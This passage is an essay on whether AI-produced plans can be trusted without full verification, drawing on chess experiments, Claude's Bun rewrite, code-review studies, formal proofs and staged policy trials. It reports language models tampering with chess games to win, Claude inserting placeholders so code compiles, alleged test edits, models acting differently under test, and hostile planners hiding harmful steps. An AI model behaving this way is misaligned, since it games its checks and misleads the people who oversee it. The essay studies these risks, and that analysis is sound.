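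Even if a pandemic plan came from an honest source, people who sell fake medicines or steal relief money would study it for weaknesses, and they could keep looking after the government had fixed the ones it knew about. The source would therefore need a record of success against people trying to defeat its plans. If the source itself were hostile, even that record might not be enough, because some language models can recognise tests and could behave differently outside them.

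### Language models told to win at chess

An AI can also cause trouble while pursuing the goal its users gave it. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some newer models, trained to reason at length before they act, often interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Some older models did this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

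The models had the same goal as an ordinary chess engine, but they could act on more than the board. This made chess part of a rich domain, where outcomes worse than a lost game were possible.

Interference also makes a track record misleading. Someone who counted only the recorded wins would conclude that these models were excellent chess players, but the wins would no longer measure what the user cared about. A government that judged a planner by the number of reported infections could have the same problem, since discouraging people from getting tested would also reduce that number.

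The harm could also fall on outsiders. Suppose developers test an AI agent's hacking skills in a setting they believe is isolated, and the agent gets into the computers of a real company that had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it.

When a chess engine makes a mistake, the person who chose to use it bears the loss. A system that can act outside its task can harm people who never agreed to rely on it, so its users can no longer decide alone how much risk to accept.

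### Generality, training or a careless setup

The interference in the chess experiment has several possible explanations, with different consequences for the unverifiable-plan argument. One is that general systems tend to consider actions outside the task. A chess engine searches only over moves, whereas a language model has learned about computers and people and can generate other actions that might lead to a win. A pandemic planner would need at least as much general knowledge. If generality is the main cause, the safety of chess engines, structure predictors and layout programs is very little evidence that planners are safe, and the defender is right to treat narrow domains as a special case.

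But the older models in the chess experiment were general systems too. They interfered once the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work, so at least some of them already had the ability. Generality may make a system able to interfere without making it likely to try.

Training could explain the difference. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and if a model sometimes earns the reward by getting around the task, training will strengthen that habit. Or the newer models may have been better at thinking of alternatives to normal play. The models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

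If training is the main cause, the problem is what training selects for. AlphaChip's reward also differed from what engineers wanted, but they could check the result by measuring the finished layout. Developers might be able to train general systems to respect limits, and a planner trained this way would deserve more trust. They would still need evidence that the training had worked in situations with higher stakes than any test. This supports the weak reading, because the case for acting on a plan would depend on how people had trained and tested its source.

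The last explanation is that the people who set up the experiment were at fault. Stockfish wouldn't have interfered with the game whatever computer it ran on, but a language model can use any access it has. The researchers at Palisade could have let their models send only legal moves. If poor precautions are the main cause, the objector has a better case, because people could give a general system the limits a chess engine has by design and then rely on it for similar reasons.

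These explanations may all be partly right. Researchers could learn more by giving the same model different levels of access, or by giving the same access to models that differ only in their training.

Better precautions would still have limits. Their designers have to anticipate routes that a more capable system might find, and Yudkowsky's point 28 is that people can't search all of its options. Restricting a system's access also protects people only until they act on its output. A chess move affects only the board, but a pandemic plan is useful only if officials carry it out in the world that the restrictions were meant to protect.

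## Whether high-stakes plans can be given the same protections

People could make a pandemic plan safer by checking it more thoroughly, or by carrying it out in a way that lets them notice a mistake and stop. Software developers already do both with AI-written programs that are too long for anyone to read in full.

### A million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that developers use to build and run JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of Bun's bugs came from memory mistakes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.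 Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source.

The translation added about a million lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once. One copy would write a piece of code, and two others would look for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which are written in a third language and so could run on both versions. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should have done. Sumner made the Rust version Bun's main code once it had passed the tests on every platform.

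Claude sometimes met a target without doing what Sumner wanted. When he asked it to make the code compile, it substituted placeholders for functions that had errors. The placeholders compile, so catching them takes a further check, such as testing what those functions are supposed to do.

Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks nearly the same in both languages. The line checks that a condition holds and also adds a file to a list. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that goes to users, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version and failed for some users. Someone comparing the old and new code side by side could easily have approved the new line.

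Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, makes the obvious objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asks how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old version could be good enough for a million lines of code nobody had reviewed.

He is right that passing the tests doesn't show the code has no bugs. But the new program only had to do what the old one did, so the old code served as a very detailed specification. Rust's compiler also rules out many memory mistakes, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have switched off some of its checks. Neither protection helps if the specification is wrong, and the translation copied at least one counting error from the Zig version.

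The tests could also have changed. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of adjusting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but someone could still have edited them.

Bun's developers relied on real use as well as tests. Anthropic started using the Rust version in Claude Code, its programming tool, in June. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun seemed to be running on millions of devices. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, tried the Rust version on failures it had run into with the old one, such as memory leaks, before launching a service on it. The first stable release followed on 20 August (Bun, 2026).

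This gave the developers a lot of evidence about crashes and slowdowns, which users notice and report. But a security hole can go unnoticed on millions of devices until an attacker finds it. Two weeks after the stable release, Bun (2026) published an update that fixed 202 issues, including an insecure way of checking a website's identity. Nothing suggests that the translation caused this flaw. Bun's insecure check had matched the behaviour of part of Node.js, the older program Bun is meant to replace, so a test comparing the two would have passed it.

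### How much of the code people review

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review and that only agents had reviewed 59% of the rest. So about 84% had no recorded review by a person, although someone may have read them without commenting.

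*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Part of the difference between studies probably comes from how they count. Suppose one project merges 9,000 changes without review, and nine others each merge 100 changes after reviewing them. About 91% of the changes are merged without review, but the median project merges none that way.

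Projects that merge changes without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This suggests that developers save their attention for the changes they consider risky. That is sensible for a single change, but developers use tests to check everything else. If an agent weakens a test and nobody reviews the change, a fault can later get through in code that somebody did review.

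*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' changes faster than people's on average, though changes from four of the five agents studied attracted more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code. None of these figures measures how much more often reviewers approve good changes than bad ones, which the approval formula requires.

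Proposals can pile up quickly, as they did in the Bun project. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's AI agent on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found more than 5,000 open requests of all kinds shortly before the stable release. Both are critics of the project, and an open request does no harm until someone merges it. But a team that receives dozens of proposals a day has to either review them less thoroughly or accept fewer of them.

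### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stronger check than tests. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. If an AI writes a proof in such a language, a computer can check it even if nobody can follow it. Mathematicians have to read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and they can miss an error for years, as they did when they accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years.

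However, the computer only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. Mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes exactly two apart, such as 11 and 13. If someone writes "at most two apart" instead, each prime forms a pair with itself, and the statement becomes easy to prove. The proof would be valid but wouldn't settle the original question. People can at least focus on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

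Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, want to extend this kind of check to decisions about tax and self-driving cars. An authority would publish a precise rule φ. The AI would receive inputs *x* and return an answer *y*, together with a proof that

φ(*x*, *y*) = 1

meaning that the answer obeys the rule. If the rule is a tax of 20% on income above 10,000 and someone earned 50,000, the AI can prove that she owes 8,000. It can't prove that she really earned 50,000 or that 20% is the right rate. Avni and colleagues exclude both kinds of question from what their method covers. They also have users lock the question, answer and proof into a permanent record before acting, which helps auditors assign responsibility afterwards.

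A pandemic planner could similarly prove that its plan never uses more vaccine than the factories can make, or that hospitals stay below capacity in a particular model of the epidemic. Such proofs would be well worth having, because they would catch some mistakes whether or not the planner was honest. But the government would still depend on the epidemic model, and like the users of the provability oracle, it could only ask for proofs of things it had thought to write down.

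### Knowing what to check

Christiano's claim that checking is much easier than producing applies to far more than formal proofs. When a reader asked for examples, he listed several:

- In computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it.
- You can tell whether someone has written good software more easily than you could write it, if you can use the program, ask for explanations and have the author write tests.
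- Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains what they observe much more easily than they could have invented it.
- You can tell whether a computer chip is good by running it.

He thinks the same is true of philosophy and forecasting, though he admits that the evidence there is less objective.

Several of Christiano's examples include a trial. A customer runs the chip, a user tries the software, and he says judging a machine learning paper may require other people to repeat the experiment. He also thinks people could judge a chip's design and manufacturing process without running it, but says he has less first-hand experience of that. His list is strong evidence that people can check most research eventually, but weaker evidence that they could approve a plan of several thousand steps before anyone has carried out the first step.

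John Wentworth, the researcher who tested the one-hose air conditioner, answers that the hard part is often knowing what questions to ask. A non-programmer can see that a program works, but may never think to ask whether another programmer could understand or change it. He says the same problem makes his view hard to illustrate, since the clearest examples come from fields where everyone already knows what to look for. He also disputes the software example, because to prove that a program does what you want, you first have to describe exactly what you want, and he thinks this is usually about as hard as writing the program.

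Wentworth believes most things in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he hasn't noticed. Critics replied that judging whether a chair is comfortable is much easier than making one. But Wentworth has had a sore neck from looking at a screen at a bad angle, and it took him some effort to work out why.

Christiano and Wentworth are partly addressing different questions. Christiano compares the difficulty of checking something with the difficulty of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether people can check everything that matters. If checking a plan takes a hundredth of the effort of writing it, people can check plans a hundred times more demanding than any they could write, but a sufficiently capable planner could still exceed that limit. Wentworth's argument also holds if only one property is hard to check, provided people can't survive without it.

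Wentworth's argument is more relevant to approving a pandemic plan in advance, because the ministers aren't deciding whether to write the plan themselves. Christiano's argument still matters for how much they can get from the planner, since they may be able to recognise good virology they couldn't have produced.

### When the source is trying to pass the check

Other readers objected that Christiano's examples come from people doing honest work. In espionage or fraud, where people design their work to mislead whoever checks it, checking may be harder than producing. The experiments with lying chess advisers also suggest this.

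Christiano replied that someone who tries their hardest to make a chip that people will think is useful will usually make a useful one, because a convincing fake is harder to build. He added that if a deceiver does build a convincing fake, recognising an argument that exposes the fake is easier than building the fake was.

The first reply is convincing when buyers can measure the thing they care about. If a chip can't calculate, they will find out within a day of using it. But a saboteur could hide an extra function in a chip that works well. Similarly, a very useful pandemic plan could contain one step that benefits the planner at everyone else's expense.

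The second reply depends on somebody finding the argument. People could use other AI systems to look for faults, as Sumner did with his extra copies of Claude, which caught serious bugs. But the copies shared the same model, so they may also have shared blind spots. Someone also has to judge the argument. If an expert can confirm a hidden fault in the plan by checking one calculation, it hardly matters who found it. But a fault may depend on how millions of people will behave two years later, and then the ministers may just have two AI systems that disagree.

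### Steps that people can undo

If nobody can settle the question by reading the plan, the government can try part of it. The government would want to be able to undo each step and see its results before taking the next one. The early steps would also have to resemble the later ones, or their success would be weak evidence that the later ones will work.

Suppose a country has *N* regions and the probability that a plan is bad is *q*. A bad plan does harm *H* in each region that adopts it. If the whole country adopts the plan at once, the expected harm is

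*qNH*

If one region tries it first and has a chance *d* of revealing that it is bad, the expected harm is

*qH*[1 + (1 − *d*)(*N* − 1)]

If the plan is bad, the first region suffers the harm with or without a trial, and the others suffer it only if the trial misses the problem. With 50 regions, a 20% chance that the plan is bad and a 90% chance of detection, the trial reduces the expected harm from 10*H* to 1.18*H*. If the harm appears only after the trial ends, the chance of detection *d* is zero and the trial does not reduce the expected harm.

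A trial also delays the benefits of a good plan. Suppose the trial takes two years, and a good plan would bring each region a benefit *B* per year. There is an 80% chance that 49 regions needlessly lose two years of that benefit, an expected loss of 78.4*B*. The trial saves 8.82*H*, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than about nine times *B*. This calculation slightly overstates the trial's value because it assumes that the trial never leads to the rejection of a good plan.

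Waiting does much more harm in a pandemic. If infections double every week, there will be sixteen times as many by the end of a four-week trial, when the rest of the country can start the plan. A government could shorten the trial, but then it would see only the effects that appear quickly. It would do better to test parts of the plan, such as vaccine distribution or public warnings, before any pandemic, though it can't know exactly which disease it will face.

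Some steps can't be undone even on a small scale. If the plan used a vaccine designed to spread from person to person, giving it to one village might let it spread everywhere, with no later chance to stop it. The government could insist on a plan without such steps. That would rule out some dangerous plans, and perhaps also the most effective one.

### Success at the first attempt

An AI planner might need trials as much as its users do. One online debate considered whether a superhuman AI could design molecule-sized machines and get them right the first time. The sceptic argued that the necessary data don't exist. Just as physicists needed particle accelerators to learn what happens at high energies, the designer of a new kind of molecular machine would have to measure its molecules. If that is true, an AI will have to run experiments to carry out ambitious plans, and people will have a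 chance to watch them.

The person on the other side thought that a much more capable AI could learn far more from existing data than people can. Someone in the 1500s might have wrongly said that nobody would ever know what the sun is made of, since nobody could go there and take a sample. The AI also wouldn't need to predict every molecule, only to find one design made of parts it could predict. This person leaned towards thinking an AI could do it, but wouldn't have bet on either answer at even odds.

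They also pointed out that a plan can contain its own experiments. It might include instructions to mix two substances and then choose the next step according to what happens. Such a plan uses trial and error without anybody outside the laboratory seeing the results. So even if the sceptic is right, people gain protection only if they insist on seeing the results at each stage and can stop.

The sceptic's opponent wanted plans that would still be safe if either of them was wrong. For a government, this would mean keeping the stages even if the planner said they were unnecessary, which would cause some delay if the planner was right.

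In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for making AI safe work. He thinks they won't get those retries, because failing on the first critical try would kill everyone. He also thinks they won't have the time, because he expects that two years after one group can build a system that could destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

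He considers whether researchers could bring on the dangerous problems early, in weaker systems that can't kill anyone. They would have to predict which problems will appear later, make them appear sooner, and find solutions that still work in the more powerful system. He thinks this sounds hard, because many of the problems may not appear until a system can deceive its programmers.

If he is right about the danger, dividing the plan into stages doesn't remove it. A government can stop a vaccination programme after the first town, but the AI that designed it is already running and might do something the programme doesn't include. Stages therefore protect people from a bad plan much better than from a dangerous AI. The claim that there is only one try is about systems powerful enough to kill everyone, so it gives no reason to skip the stages with weaker systems.

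### A drug and an economic programme

Suppose one AI designs a drug, and doctors put it through the usual trials. Another AI designs an economic programme that changes a country's taxes, pensions, tariffs and banking rules, and the government adopts it all at once. Nobody understands why either should work. The table compares the drug and the programme on the six features that protect the chess player.

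| Protection | Drug in staged trials | Programme adopted at once | What the programme could gain, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion ignores the reader | Largely, if the AI scores molecules only on their predicted effects in the body | No, because success depends on how officials and the public react | Score only economic results and leave persuasion to people. The planner may then choose something the public rejects |
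| People know the rules | Only in part | Only in part, and people change their behaviour in response | Use only familiar taxes and subsidies. This excludes new kinds of policy |
| Output carries few messages | A molecule can't argue for itself | No, because thousands of pages can persuade readers or hide a harmful clause | Let the AI choose among 16 reforms that people wrote, which takes four bits. It can't then invent a better one |
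| Users can see failures | Doctors compare patients who received the drug with others who didn't | There is no second copy of the country to compare | Start in regions chosen at random and measure the results. This takes years |
| Many comparable trials | Often thousands of patients | One | Dozens of regions at most, and they affect one another |
| Bounded loss | A small group at first | The whole country | Limit spending and set an end date. The benefits will also be smaller |

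The first three features don't give the drug full protection, and most of its safety comes from the other three. Chemists first test it in cells and animals. Doctors then give it to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, and can stop at any stage. Even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular serious side effect, by the rule of three there could still be about a thousand cases among the next million. This is one reason doctors keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale.

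Trials would protect patients less well from a hostile designer, which could choose a molecule whose harm appears only after ten years. Doctors could run the trials longer, but patients who need the drug would have to wait.

Trying the programme in a few regions could give it much of the same protection, but results in some regions predict results across a country less reliably than results in some patients predict results in others. Suppose a region cuts its business tax and gains 1,000 jobs, 900 of which moved from neighbouring regions. If every region made the same cut, each would gain only about 100. The government could reduce this error by also counting jobs in the neighbouring regions, if it thought to do so.

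An end date also changes what the government is testing. A company may build a factory in response to a permanent tax cut, but not one that might end in two years. A trial that is easy to reverse can therefore make a good policy look useless. A longer trial would be more realistic, but the government would be slower to stop a bad policy.

Some parts of the programme can't be tried on a small scale. If a government announces that it might stop guaranteeing bank deposits, people may withdraw their money before the trial begins. The government could leave that part out and adopt the rest, but the planner may have chosen the parts to work together, so removing one could make the others fail. It could instead ask for a programme in which each part is useful by itself, but that programme would probably be less ambitious.

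Testing how a programme's parts interact takes more regions than most countries have. A programme with five parts has 32 possible combinations, including the one with no parts. A country with 50 regions could test most combinations in only one or two regions each, too few to tell the policy's effect from that of a good harvest or a factory closing. Testing the parts one after another, for two years each, would take ten years.

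A country in the middle of a banking crisis can't wait ten years, or even two. Its government could use a familiar programme that it expects to work moderately well, or adopt the AI's programme based on little besides its trust in the planner.
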